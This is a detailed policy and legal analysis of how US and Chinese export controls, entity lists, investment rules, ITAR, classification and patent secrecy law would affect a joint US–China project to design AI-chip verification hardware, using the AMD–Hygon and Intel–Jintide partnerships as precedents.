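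One reason is License Exception ENC, which allows an American company to share encryption technology with its foreign employees, individual contractors and interns for internal work, including developing new products. The company's Chinese employee could therefore read the notes on Design B's encryption module without an individual licence, but the visitor from Shanghai would need one. Hiring her as a contractor would help only if the work were internal to the company, and a design being developed with a Chinese partner is hard to describe that way.

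The visitor's employer may also trigger a licence requirement. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) states that exports of these items to organisations with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China need a licence, even if the organisation is located elsewhere. BIS could regard showing a file to the laboratory's representative as an export to the laboratory. The guidance dates from May, but the November rule is unlikely to have relaxed this requirement, because BIS presented that rule as a way to stop companies from avoiding controls through third countries.

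The EAR forbid anyone to proceed with a transaction knowing that a violation will follow. The American team therefore can't rely on the deemed-export exemption if it knows that the visitor will reproduce a controlled layout without a licence after she returns to Shanghai.

These limits suggest a narrower arrangement, in which Chinese inspectors could examine the layout of a Design A chip in a secure room in California, copy nothing, and take home only their conclusion. A conclusion such as "We found no hidden circuit" does not explain how the chip reaches its performance, so it is probably not 3E001 technology. The arrangement would suit a review of a finished design better than joint design, which requires engineers to take ideas away and work on them. The American team would need BIS to confirm that the exemption covers inspectors who work for a Chinese organisation. Chinese law would determine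 what the inspectors could disclose in return.

### The same file in three places

Suppose an American engineer wants to show a Chinese colleague the layout of an AI chip containing Design A. The layout file is controlled under 3E001 as technology for a chip classified under 3A090.

If the American opens the file on a screen in California and the colleague reads it, that is a deemed export to China. The exemption in § 742.6 means it needs no licence under the AI-chip controls, unless BIS treats it as an export to a Chinese organisation.

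If the American emails the file to her in Shanghai, that is an actual export. The exemption does not apply, so the export needs a licence. A licence would still be needed if she normally worked in California and were only visiting her family, or if the American flew to Shanghai and showed her the file on a laptop.

If the American shows her the file at a meeting in Geneva, taking it there is an export to Switzerland, which should no longer need a licence now that BIS has repealed the worldwide requirement. Showing it to her is a deemed reexport to China, which the exemption covers. But if she has come on behalf of the Shanghai laboratory, the requirement for organisations with headquarters in China may apply even in Switzerland.

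Switzerland matters more for encryption technology, to which the exemption does not apply. Under § 734.20, a foreign laboratory authorised to receive such technology can share it with some employees from third countries without making a deemed reexport. The employee must be permanent staff, the release must take place where the laboratory operates or in the United States, and the laboratory must have effective procedures against diversion. It must also meet one of several other conditions, such as a security clearance for the employee from the host government, or a non-disclosure agreement combined with screening.

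The screening checks whether an employee has "substantive contacts" with people from countries under a US arms embargo. BIS presumes that an employee with such contacts poses a risk of diversion, but Chinese nationality alone does not disqualify anyone. This route could therefore work for a Chinese cryptographer who has settled in Zurich. It suits a joint project badly, because its Chinese members need regular contact with colleagues in China.

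The table compares the chip layout with two other files. An asterisk marks answers that depend on the exemption still being in force and on BIS not treating the release as a release to a Chinese organisation.

| File | Shown to her in California | Sent to her in Shanghai | Shown to her in Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-chip layout (3E001 for a 3A090 chip) | No licence\* | Licence | No licence\* |
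| Notes on developing encryption (5E002) | Licence, unless ENC covers her as a US company's employee, contractor or intern | Licence, unless ENC covers her or her employer as part of a US company | Licence, unless ENC covers her or she is permanent staff of an authorised laboratory |
| Notes on making gate-all-around transistors (3E905) | Licence; a general licence may cover existing staff | Licence | Licence, unless a general licence or the rule for permanent staff covers her |

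### Americans who help Chinese chip factories

Deemed-export rules apply only to technology and source code that are subject to the EAR. eCFR's *§ 744.6 Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"* can apply even when an American handles something entirely Chinese.

US persons include citizens and green-card holders anywhere in the world, companies organised under US law, and anyone physically in the United States. A Chinese engineer working in California is therefore both a foreign person under the deemed-export rules and a US person under § 744.6.

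The section requires US persons to get a licence for certain activities involving items that are not subject to the EAR. In the version of August 2026, three of these concern chipmaking in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo:

- supplying any item that they know a company with headquarters or an ultimate parent in one of these places will use to develop or produce chips at a facility that makes advanced-node chips
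- supplying electronics-related equipment, materials, software or technology in Category 3 of the control list for chip development or production at such a company's facility, if they don't know whether it makes advanced-node chips
- supplying certain advanced chipmaking equipment, or its software and technology, whatever the use

For logic chips, "advanced-node" means a process of 16/14 nanometres or smaller, or one that uses non-planar transistors. No licence exceptions cover these activities. BIS generally presumes it will refuse applications for China, though it reviews some case by case, for example when an unrestricted item would do the same job.

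### Whether design advice is covered

An American engineer living in Shanghai might advise a Chinese company on where to put Design A's logging block in the company's own AI chip.

Much of what the engineer knows may be US-origin technology. Advice that draws on it is subject to the EAR, so the ordinary classification rules apply and the chipmaking restrictions in § 744.6 do not. Those restrictions matter when the engineer works with the company's own files, though some of these may also be subject to the EAR if the company made them with American design software.

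For Chinese files outside the EAR, the answer depends on what the engineer does with them. The chipmaking restrictions apply to people who authorise a shipment or transmission, carry out a delivery, or service an item. They cover approving the transmission of the corrected layout to a factory, because technology counts as an item, but not telling the company that the logging block is in the wrong place. It is less clear whether they cover a written correction that the engineer drafts and sends to the factory, but BIS accepts requests for advisory opinions on such questions.

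Whether a licence is needed also depends on where the chip will be made. A Chinese factory that could produce a leading AI chip would almost certainly be an advanced-node facility, so approving the transfer of a Design A layout to it would need a licence. These restrictions would not cover sending the layout to a factory in Taiwan, although the foreign direct product rule might apply. For Design B, the partners could choose a Chinese factory that makes only 28-nanometre planar chips. They would need to check beforehand what the factory makes, because an American who doesn't know can need a licence even for fairly ordinary chip technology.

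Finally, the chipmaking restrictions exempt individuals who work for a company headquartered in the United States or a partner country in Country Groups A:5 and A:6, unless an organisation headquartered in China, Macau or another embargoed country owns a majority of the company. An American employed by a Californian company could therefore approve the transfer without a licence, but one employed by the Shanghai laboratory could not. If someone works for both, only their work for the Californian company is exempt. The exemption covers only individuals, so the Californian company itself would still need a licence to send the file.

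Ordinary design advice is therefore mostly outside the chipmaking restrictions. But § 744.6 also forbids US persons to support Chinese military intelligence without a licence, and "support" includes any service or employment they know may assist it. The exemptions for published information and for employees of American companies do not apply to this rule. If a Chinese military intelligence body joined the verification project, even advice on an EAR99 signing circuit could need a licence, and BIS would review the application with a presumption of denial. US government employees and their support contractors may provide such help under a legally authorised government programme, so an official project could work with partners that a private one would have to avoid.

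## Rules on partner organisations and joint ventures

US law also restricts exports to particular organisations. If the Shanghai laboratory is one of them, an American engineer needs a licence to send it even a simple signing circuit that most other Chinese laboratories could receive without a licence. Other rules limit the companies that Americans may set up with Chinese partners and the research that subsidised American chipmakers may share.

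### How an Entity List entry works

The Entity List names foreign organisations that may not receive some or all items subject to the EAR without a licence. Officials can list an organisation that has broken no law, but under § 744.16 of the EAR they must reasonably believe that it is involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved.

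A committee from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, sometimes joined by the Treasury, decides who goes on the list. Under the procedures reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, it adds an organisation by majority vote but removes one only by unanimous vote, so one reluctant agency can hold up a removal. An agency that loses a vote can take the matter to two higher bodies and finally to the President. A listed organisation can ask for removal in writing but can't appeal a refusal through the ordinary export-control process. A joint project therefore shouldn't plan on getting a partner off the list in time.

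Each entry sets out which items need a licence and how BIS will review applications. Entries for Chinese AI and chip companies typically cover everything subject to the EAR, including EAR99 items. Many carry a presumption of denial, which means BIS will refuse unless the applicant gives it a strong reason not to. Others allow case-by-case review for some items. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, faces a presumption of denial for items needed only for its most advanced processes and case-by-case review for the rest. An American supplier to a Design B project would therefore have a better chance of a licence if the project used SMIC's older production lines rather than its 7-nanometre ones.

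Exporters can't use licence exceptions for listed organisations, except in narrow cases that don't help here. License Exception ENC would let the California laboratory send an encryption module to a private Shanghai laboratory, but not if the Shanghai laboratory is listed.

The licence requirement applies when the listed organisation is the buyer, an intermediary, the recipient or the end user. It doesn't apply to what the organisation sends to the United States. US export rules would therefore allow a listed laboratory to tell the Californian designers that their device leaks its private key, but the designers would need a licence to send back an unpublished correction.

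A partner's listing also makes conversations harder. Answering a question about ordinary tamper sensors normally requires no licence. But if a Chinese engineer attends a workshop on behalf of a listed laboratory, answering that engineer's question probably counts as an export to the laboratory and requires one. Published information remains outside the EAR, so both sides could still discuss a public specification.

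BIS can also list an address without naming an organisation, when it believes people are using the address to divert goods. The same licence requirements then apply to every organisation there, so a small testing company could be affected merely because it rents space at that address.

### How footnotes 1 and 4 reach foreign-made items

An ordinary entry covers foreign-made goods only if they are already subject to the EAR, for example because American content makes up too much of their value. Two footnotes in the list extend this coverage. Footnote 1 applies to Huawei and many of its affiliates, and footnote 4 applies to organisations that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) connects with Chinese supercomputers or advanced AI chips. BIS explained in a January 2025 notice that, for a footnote 4 entry, "items subject to the EAR" includes certain foreign-produced items.

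A foreign-made item falls under either footnote if it meets two conditions:

- *How it was made.* The item is the direct product of certain controlled technology or software for electronics, computers or telecommunications, or it comes from a factory where an essential piece of equipment is such a product. Footnote 4 also counts encryption technology and software.
- *Where it is going.* The exporter knows that an organisation with the footnote is a party to the transaction, or that the item will go into something that the organisation makes, buys or orders, or will help to develop or produce it.

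The Japanese laboratory's Design B units contain 20 per cent controlled American content, normally too little to require a US licence for an unlisted Chinese buyer. If the buyer is Cambricon, a Chinese AI-chip designer listed under footnote 4, the units probably need a licence despite the low percentage, because most chip factories use American equipment. They would also need one if the laboratory sold them to an unlisted server maker, knowing that they would go into servers Cambricon had ordered.

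The footnotes cover ordinary electronics that the advanced-computing foreign direct product rule does not. Moving the work to a third country might otherwise free a simple monitoring device from US control, but it does little for a partner under either footnote.

### Which partners are on the list

Many of the organisations best qualified to design a verification chip are on the US Entity List. BIS added Cambricon's companies in December 2022 for acquiring, and trying to acquire, American items to support China's military modernisation, and said they had close ties to organisations that support the Chinese military (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022). It gave broader reasons for listing Biren, another AI-chip designer, arguing that advanced chips can provide AI capabilities for weapons and surveillance (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). By that reasoning, a company's skill at designing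 AI chips, which a joint Design A project would need, counts in favour of listing it.

The table gives the date BIS added each organisation. BIS often amends entries, so an exporter has to check the current list before every shipment.

| Kind of partner | Organisation | Entity List status |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Huawei, including its chip arm HiSilicon | Added May 2019; footnote 1 |
| Chip designer | Hygon | Added June 2019; footnote 4 since October 2022 |
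| Chip designer | Cambricon | Added December 2022; footnote 4 |
| Chip designer | Biren | Added October 2023; footnote 4 |
| Chip designer | Sophgo | Added January 2025; footnote 4 |
| Foundry | SMIC | Added December 2020 |
| State institute | Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology | Added June 2019; footnote 4 since October 2022 |
| University | Harbin Institute of Technology | Added June 2020; footnote 4 since October 2022 |
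| University | Tsinghua University | No entry of its own as of September 2025 |
| AI laboratory | Zhipu | Added January 2025 |
| AI laboratory | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Added March 2025 |

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence is a non-profit institute that has helped host international meetings on AI safety, which makes it a natural partner for verification research. But American researchers would need a licence to send it any unpublished design.

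A neutral company outside China can also be listed. In November 2026 the Commerce Department listed Megaspeed, a Singapore company, and six others over concerns that AI chips were being diverted (Pereira, 2026, *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*). A project that placed its prototypes with a third-country data-centre operator could suddenly lose access to that operator if it were listed.

### Subsidiaries and the 50 per cent rule

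An Entity List entry normally applies only to the organisation it names, not to subsidiaries that are separate legal entities. However, BIS treats ownership by a listed organisation as a warning sign that the exporter must investigate.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) changed this in September 2025 with its affiliates rule. Under the rule, a foreign company faces the same restrictions as its listed owners if together they own at least 50 per cent of it, directly or indirectly. The rule also covers companies owned by organisations on the bureau's Military End-User List and by some organisations under US sanctions.

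Suppose two shareholders with listed owners or listings of their own invest in the Shanghai laboratory:

- Listed company X owns 60 per cent of a holding company, which owns 30 per cent of the laboratory.
- Listed company Y owns 25 per cent of the laboratory directly.

X owns more than half of the holding company, so the holding company is itself restricted and its whole 30 per cent stake in the laboratory counts. Adding Y's 25 per cent gives 55 per cent, so the rule covers the laboratory. If X owned only 40 per cent of the holding company, the holding company's stake would not count. The total would be 25 per cent and the rule would not cover the laboratory, though the warning sign would remain.

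The Bureau of Industry and Security suspended the rule for a year from 10 November 2025, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. Since verification research would take years, a team choosing a partner in December 2026 should check the partner's owners as if the rule already applied.

The rule matters most for joint ventures. If an American company and a listed Chinese company each owned half of a new verification company in Shanghai, the rule would apply the Chinese owner's restrictions to the new company. The American owner would then need a licence to send designs to its own joint venture. A 49 per cent Chinese stake would avoid the automatic requirement, but BIS could still list the joint venture by name.

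### Military, supercomputer and chip-factory uses

Two further rules depend on what the recipient will do with an item, so they can apply to partners on no list at all.

Under section 744.21, an exporter needs a licence to send certain items to China if it knows they are intended, even partly, for a military end use or a Chinese "military end user" (Bureau of Industry and Security). Military end users include the armed forces, the police, intelligence bodies and any organisation whose work is meant to support military uses. BIS publishes a list of such users, but an unlisted organisation can still meet the definition.

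The rule applies only to items on a special list, which includes the general-purpose chips in entry 3A991 and mass-market encryption products but not EAR99 items. An American team would therefore not need a licence under § 744.21 to send a Design B unit classified as EAR99 for use in a military data centre, but would need one to send a loose 3A991 chip to repair it. An agreement that covered military computing would constantly trigger this rule, and would also trigger the separate ban on supporting military intelligence.

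The supercomputer restriction in section 744.23 could apply to Design B in a large Chinese AI cluster. The February 2025 version of the section, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, allows no licence exceptions to this restriction, so the California laboratory couldn't rely on ENC to install encrypted monitoring devices across such a cluster.

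Section 744.23 also requires a licence for *any* item subject to the EAR if the exporter knows that someone will use it to develop or produce chips to be made at a Chinese facility that makes advanced-node chips. This creates an exception to one of the most favourable answers for Design A, that the American team probably needs no licence to send China a block that only signs log entries. The team does need a licence if it knows that its partner plans to build the block into an AI chip and have a 7-nanometre factory in Shanghai make the chip.

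A separate paragraph covers chip-design software and technology for an advanced-node chip that a factory in China will produce. Neither paragraph applies if a factory in Taiwan will make the chip, although the controls on the finished AI chip still apply. Design B avoids both paragraphs if its processor comes from a factory that makes only 28-nanometre planar chips. As under § 744.6, an exporter who doesn't know what a Chinese factory makes still needs a licence for many kinds of chip-related software and technology.

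BIS applies much the same presumption of denial as under § 744.6, and again reviews applications case by case where an unrestricted foreign item does the same job. Signing circuits are common worldwide, so an applicant could argue that the block in Design A has such an equivalent. That would be harder to argue for a novel tamper-proof enclosure, the component that would benefit most from joint design.

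### China's lists of American firms

China has comparable lists. Its *unreliable entity list* can bar a foreign organisation from trading with China and making new investments there. Its *export control list* bars Chinese companies from sending dual-use items (goods and technology with both civilian and military uses) to the organisations on it.

In April 2025, China added 11 American organisations to its unreliable entity list and 16 to its export control list. On 9 November 2026, its Commerce Ministry extended the suspension of both sets of measures for two months from the following day, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026) and *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). During the suspension, Chinese companies must still apply to deal with the 11 firms, and exporters must apply for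 licences to send dual-use items to the 16.

Most of the 11 make drones or other defence equipment, so the listings wouldn't stop a typical chip company from joining a verification project. A more relevant listing came in October 2025, when China put TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to analyse them, on the unreliable entity list and forbade people and organisations in China to cooperate with it or send it data. A joint project needs this kind of analysis to check that manufactured chips match their published design. An inspection company that reports on Chinese chips without Beijing's agreement may no longer be able to work with Chinese partners.

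The Chinese suspensions expire at about the same time as the American suspension of the affiliates rule. Xinhua describes the Chinese extensions as part of implementing what the two governments agreed in their eighth round of trade talks. If that agreement broke down in January 2027, a project could face new restrictions from both sides within days, even if its own work had not changed.

### Joint companies and subsidised chipmakers

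The partners might want to set up a company to own the design, employ the engineers and order the prototypes. US outbound-investment rules, which the Treasury Department has administered since January 2025, apply to this step. They cover US persons who form a joint venture with a Chinese partner, buy a share in a Chinese company or set up a new business in China, if they know the company will do certain work on chips, quantum technology or AI.

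For chips, the rules have two levels:

- *Prohibited.* Americans may not take part in a venture that designs chips at or above the 3A090.a thresholds. The ban also covers ventures that make advanced-node chips, use advanced packaging or develop chip-design software.
- *Notifiable.* Americans may take part in a venture that designs, makes or packages less advanced chips, but they must notify the Treasury within 30 days of completing the deal.

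A venture to design an H100-class chip containing Design A is therefore prohibited, but one that designs only the 28-nanometre processor for Design B can go ahead with notification. A venture that designs a separate verification processor and places it in the same package as an AI chip might also be prohibited because of the packaging, even if the processor is slow.

These rules apply to investments and joint companies. A research contract between two laboratories, with no shares and no joint company, normally falls outside them, so partners can avoid the rules by keeping their organisations separate. The Treasury can also exempt a transaction in the national interest. In December 2025 Congress gave the programme a basis in statute and gave the Treasury 450 days, until March 2027, to write new regulations, so what the rules cover could change during a project.

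The CHIPS Act of 2022 also bars companies that took American subsidies to build chip factories from knowingly carrying out joint research or technology licensing with a "foreign entity of concern" on technology that raises national security concerns. The term covers organisations under the jurisdiction of the Chinese government, including an unlisted private laboratory in Shanghai. If a company breaks the rule, the Commerce Department can recover the full subsidy.

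The restricted technology includes chips that Commerce considers critical to national security and electronics that the EAR control for national security or regional stability. Design A inside an AI chip clearly qualifies. A basic signing circuit on an old process may not, but a subsidised company risking billions of dollars would probably want written confirmation. Work on technical standards doesn't count as joint research under the department's regulations.

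The research limit affects manufacturers more than designers. TSMC, Samsung and Micron all won factory subsidies, while Nvidia, which owns no chip factories, received none. In August 2025 the US government converted most of Intel's unpaid subsidies into shares, and Intel announced that the repayment terms attached to its earlier grants would end. Those terms were in Intel's contract with the government, but the research limit is in the statute, so a team that wanted Intel as a partner would need to establish how much of the limit still applies to Intel.

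### AMD and the Hygon ventures

American chip companies have already worked with Chinese partners in two different ways. AMD handed over a processor design under a 2016 agreement to license its server-processor technology to ventures with THATIC, an investment company whose backers included the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the supercomputer maker Sugon. AMD expected $293 million in licence fees, plus royalties.

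The partners set up two companies. AMD owned 51 per cent of the first, Haiguang Microelectronics, which held the licensed technology and arranged manufacture. THATIC owned 70 per cent and AMD 30 per cent of the second, Hygon, which designed and sold the processors. The partners probably chose this structure because AMD's agreement with Intel restricts how AMD can pass on its rights to x86, the instruction set that AMD and Intel processors use.

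AMD supplied the first-generation Zen core and related designs, while the Chinese side supplied money, engineers and customers. Their first product, Dhyana, appeared in 2018 and was so similar to AMD's own server chip that Hygon's engineers could reuse most of AMD's code to run Linux on it. The main changes were in security, where Hygon added China's national cryptographic algorithms to the ones AMD had chosen.

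AMD kept its later designs closed. It described the arrangement as a single-generation licence and said it had taken steps to stop its partners using the technology to develop future processors. It also said it had briefed US agencies from 2015, that none had objected, and that the Commerce Department had told it before the transfer that the technology was not restricted. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2019 that some Defense Department officials had nevertheless wanted a formal security review.

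That same month BIS added Sugon, Hygon and both joint-venture companies to the Entity List, citing the military uses of Sugon's computers. AMD owned a majority of one of the joint-venture companies. It stopped sending technology and support, because it would now have needed licences even for minor help. Hygon kept what it had already received and went on selling processors. It brought out later generations that it describes as its own work, and listed its shares in Shanghai in 2022.

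The listing came after AMD had shared the design, but it stopped AMD from helping further. If BIS listed the Chinese partner halfway through a verification chip project, that partner would still understand the device well enough to look for weaknesses in it, while the American engineers could no longer send unpublished fixes. A favourable classification at the start would not prevent this, since AMD appears to have had one.

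### Intel, Tsinghua and the Jintide processor

Intel, by contrast, kept its processor closed. In January 2016 it agreed with Tsinghua University and Montage Technology, a Shanghai chip company, to develop a server processor for Chinese customers who worried about hidden functions in American hardware. The resulting product, Jintide, puts an Intel Xeon processor in the same package as Chinese-designed chips that check its behaviour while it runs.

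Intel supplied the finished Xeon silicon. Tsinghua contributed a reconfigurable processor, a chip whose circuits can be rearranged for different tasks, and Montage developed the product and sold it. Engineers from the project described the method at Hot Chips, an industry conference, in 2019:

1. A tracing chip copies the data that passes between the Xeon and outside devices, and chips on the memory modules copy what it reads from and writes to memory.
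2. The system selects a short period of this activity.
3. The reconfigurable processor works out what the Xeon should have done in that period, according to its published instruction set.
4. If the recorded behaviour differs, the system reports a possible hidden function or flaw.

The Chinese engineers didn't need the Xeon's circuit design for this, because they compared the chip's outward behaviour with public documentation. Intel shared far less than AMD had, and the partnership lasted longer. Montage has sold several generations of Jintide based on successive Xeon processors and was still launching new ones in 2025.

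Jintide is the closest commercial precedent for Design B, which also monitors a closed processor from outside. It shows that an American company and a Chinese university can combine their hardware without exchanging the design of the main chip. But its security claims are narrower than a treaty would need. The checker examines samples, so a hidden function could go undetected if it stayed inactive during the sampled periods or left no trace outside the processor. Jintide can also compare the processor's behaviour with a precise public instruction set, whereas an operator's account of an AI training run is much less exact.

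Jintide also provides assurance in only one direction. It reassures a Chinese owner about an American processor, but it gives an American verifier no reason to believe what the Chinese-designed checker reports. A jointly trusted device has to do both, so American engineers would have to examine the checker as closely as the Chinese engineers examine the Xeon's behaviour. That would require Montage and Tsinghua to disclose parts of their own design.

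The arrangement would also be much harder to repeat with an AI chip. Intel could sell ordinary Xeons to Montage because they fell below the thresholds that now apply to AI accelerators. If Nvidia supplied bare H100 chips for the same purpose, every shipment would need a licence, however little the Chinese partner learned about their design.

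## US defence-trade rules, classification and patent secrecy

US rules on military goods leave engineers almost no lawful way to work with a Chinese partner, whereas the EAR usually leave some. The State Department administers these rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). They cover "defense articles" on the US Munitions List, technical data about those articles, and "defense services", which include helping a foreigner design or make such articles. The US Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2022) consolidated the definitions in a single part of the rules. An item on the munitions list is outside the EAR, so the EAR's exceptions don't apply to it.

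### What could put a monitoring device on the munitions list

The US government moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the EAR in 1996, so encryption alone no longer makes a device a munition. Category XIII(b) of the list still covers cryptographic equipment, chips and software, but only "military or intelligence" versions. It also covers military or intelligence systems that isolate users from one another to a very high certified standard. A verification device needs strong isolation too, because the inspector's software and the operator's secrets may share a processor. However strong its isolation, a civilian device stays outside the category.

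Design B taps network links, so it could also fall under Category XI(b) in eCFR's *The United States Munitions List*. That entry covers electronics "specially designed for intelligence purposes" that monitor the electromagnetic spectrum, "regardless of transmission medium". A tap on an optical cable arguably does that. The entry doesn't define intelligence purposes, and treaty verification might count as one, since American intelligence agencies do much of the monitoring of other countries' treaty compliance. A device that both governments install openly, with the operator's knowledge, looks more like an inspection instrument than a spying tool. Even so, the team would want a "commodity jurisdiction" determination, a State Department ruling on whether the ITAR or the EAR apply.

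According to the eCFR, a programmable chip becomes a controlled part only once someone programs it for a defense article. The ITAR have no equivalent of the EAR's 25 per cent threshold for American content, so one such part can keep a foreign-made device under US control.

### How the funder can decide the matter

Category XI(a)(7) covers "developmental electronic equipment or systems funded by the Department of Defense". The US Department of State's *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2014) added the entry, which applies to contracts and other funding authorisations dated 1 July 2015 or later. It applies whatever the device's function, so a prototype that would be EAR99 if a charity funded it can become a defense article if the Defense Department funds it.

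A verification team might well apply for funding from DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, which has long supported work on secure chips. The National Security Agency (NSA) is also part of the department. The entry sets no minimum share of the budget that must come from the department, so even a small grant to a mostly private project could bring the device under the ITAR.

eCFR lists three ways out. The entry does not cover equipment that is already in production, equipment that a commodity jurisdiction determination has placed under the EAR, or equipment that the funding contract identifies "as being developed for both civil and military applications". The last of these costs one sentence in the contract, but the Defense Department has to agree to it. The team should settle the wording before it signs, and certainly before anyone sends a file to Shanghai. The claim would be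 easy to support for a verification feature, since commercial data centres already use attestation for ordinary security.

The sentence does not help if another entry lists the device or if the engineers use classified information. Category XI(c)(19) covers any part or system "being developed using classified information", whoever funds the work. An NSA cryptographer who reviewed the design for free and gave the team classified advice could therefore bring the device under the ITAR.

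The table shows the likely result for a Design B prototype that no other munitions entry covers.

| Funding and advice | Contract wording | Rules that apply |
|---|---|---|
| National Science Foundation, no classified advice | None needed | EAR |
| DARPA or NSA, no classified advice | Does not mention civil use | ITAR |
| DARPA or NSA, no classified advice | Names civil and military applications | EAR |
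| Any funder, with classified advice used in the design | Makes no difference | ITAR |

### What the ITAR would do to the exchanges

Section 126.1 of the ITAR sets a policy of denial for China. In FindLaw's copy of the January 2025 text, China is among eight countries with no listed exceptions. The policy covers imports from China as well as exports to it, so it would also affect prototypes that the Shanghai laboratory sent back. A few exemptions remain, mainly for transfers by or for the US government. Otherwise, a private team would need the President to waive the arms-embargo rules.

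An American may not even propose a transfer to China, or to someone acting on its behalf, without written approval. A description of a device's performance, price and likely availability can count as a proposal. Anyone who knows of such a proposal must immediately tell the State Department. An American company that pitched an ITAR-controlled monitoring device to Chinese officials at a workshop without approval would break the rule, and the other Americans present would have to report it.

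China's entry in the same section has no exception for verification, unlike those of some other embargoed countries. The State Department may license supplies to Sudan and South Sudan for "monitoring, verification" and peace operations case by case. These provisions concern armed conflicts, but they show that an arms embargo can contain an exception for verification.

ITAR control would also remove several of the EAR's more lenient rules on releasing technology to foreign nationals. The ITAR treat a release of technical data as an export to every country where the recipient has ever held citizenship, not just the latest one, so a release to a Canadian who was once a Chinese citizen counts as an export to China. The EAR's deemed-export exemption for AI-chip technology does not apply under the ITAR. Relying on published information also offers less protection, because helping a foreigner design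 a defense article can be a defense service even if the American uses only public information.

These rules would stop all six of the joint project's exchanges, except for material already in the public domain that the Americans sent without giving further help.

### When information becomes classified

Executive Order 13526, signed in 2009, sets the general rules for classifying national security information. Only the President, the Vice President, agency heads the President designates, and officials to whom they delegate the power may classify information for the first time. The official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause. The information must also belong to the government, be produced by or for it, or be under its control.

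That last condition protects private work. If a Californian company finds a flaw in its own chip, using its own money and no classified information, an official can't normally classify the finding just because it is dangerous. The official could classify it if the company had found the flaw under a government contract.

The information must also fall within one of the order's categories. Several could cover a verification project:

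- *Vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems relating to national security.* A report that Design B leaks its private key could qualify if US agencies relied on the device.
- *Intelligence activities, sources or methods, and cryptology.* This could cover the way American analysts would use chip logs to find an undeclared training run.
- *Scientific and technological matters relating to national security.* The government might use this for a new method of defeating tamper sensors.
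- *Foreign government information.* If Chinese officials hand over design files in confidence, the US government may have to classify them, and American engineers without clearances could then lose access to their partner's half of the design.

The order forbids officials to classify basic scientific research that is "not clearly related to the national security". This should protect a general theorem about signatures. It gives much weaker protection to a practical attack on the chip that checks a rival's data centres, because such an attack is obviously related to national security.

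The executive order on classification allows agencies to share classified information with a foreign government under a statute, the order's implementing directives or a direction from the President, or with the originating agency's consent. For classified military information, officials also consider, under a separate national disclosure policy, whether the release would benefit the United States and whether the recipient would protect the information as well as the US does. The United States has general security agreements with dozens of partners, which set out how each side will store and handle the other's secrets. None of the agreements it has made public is with China.

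A standing exchange of classified designs would therefore need a new agreement or a presidential decision. Officials could declassify a single fact, such as that a type of sensor is unreliable, without revealing how they learned it. Information declassified for China would in practice be available to everyone else too, so agencies would probably agree to release conclusions much more readily than methods.

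### Secrecy orders on patents

Patent law lets the government order secrecy for private inventions, a power the classification order does not give it. Under 35 U.S.C. 181, the Patent and Trademark Office shows sensitive applications to the Defense Department and other agencies. If an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the office must withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret, regardless of who funded the work.

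A secrecy order lasts up to a year, and the agency can renew it repeatedly. The inventor can appeal to the Commerce Secretary and claim compensation, but anyone who discloses the invention without permission may lose the patent, be fined and be imprisoned for up to two years. A little over 6,000 orders were in effect at the end of fiscal year 2022, up from about 5,800 in 2018. The office receives roughly 600,000 applications a year and typically imposed around a hundred new orders a year in the 2010s, so the risk for an average invention is tiny. The risk is higher for cryptography and tamper-proofing, because defence agencies have good reason to read those applications closely.

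The US government has used patent secrecy orders on academic and private cryptography before. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received one on a cipher device, and a group of private inventors in Seattle received one on a voice scrambler. The NSA prompted both orders. After public protests, the government withdrew them within months.

Section 184 applies even to inventions that nobody wants to keep secret. An applicant needs a foreign filing licence to seek a patent abroad for an invention made in the United States, either before filing there or within six months afterwards. The patent office usually grants the licence on the filing receipt for the American application. An applicant who files abroad without a required licence can lose the right to an American patent, although the office can forgive a genuine error.

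Article 19 of China's Patent Law similarly requires a confidentiality review before anyone applies abroad for a patent on an invention completed in China. The China National Intellectual Property Administration (CNIPA) normally has four months to decide, and can take two more in complicated cases. If the applicant files abroad without the review, China will not grant a patent on the invention. Leaking a state secret in the process can also be an offence under China's secrecy law.

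### One invention with an inventor in each country

Suppose the California engineer devises a way for Design B to sign its log so that a deleted entry always leaves a gap, and the Shanghai engineer devises a sensor mesh that erases the signing key when someone drills into the case. They want to patent the combination as a single invention.

The American licence requirement covers inventions made "in this country", and the Chinese review requirement covers inventions whose substantive content was completed in China. Neither test fits an invention that combines work done in both countries, so a careful team would assume that both laws apply. It could lose its Chinese patent by filing first in the United States without the Chinese review, or its American patent by filing first in China without the American licence.

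The team can avoid this by getting permission before it files:

1. The Californian side asks the American office for a foreign filing licence, using a description of the whole invention. It doesn't need to file a patent application first, and the answer often comes within days.
2. With the licence, the team files in China and requests the confidentiality review at the same time.
3. Once CNIPA clears the invention, the team files in the United States. If it does so within 12 months of the Chinese filing, the Paris Convention, the main treaty on patent filing, lets it keep the earlier date.

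The plan's first step is awkward because American officials see the Shanghai engineer's sensor mesh before any Chinese official has reviewed it. Article 19 covers patent applications, not requests for a licence, but other Chinese rules might restrict the disclosure. Reversing the order would create the same problem, because a Chinese government office would see the Californian engineer's half before the American office had reviewed it.

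Under § 734.10, technology in a patent application is not subject to the EAR if the US patent office has authorised filing the application abroad. The Californian side may also send an application to a foreign co-inventor for signature. These provisions cover only the application, so if the Californian engineer emailed controlled design notes to a patent lawyer in Shanghai for use in drafting it, the email would be an ordinary export.

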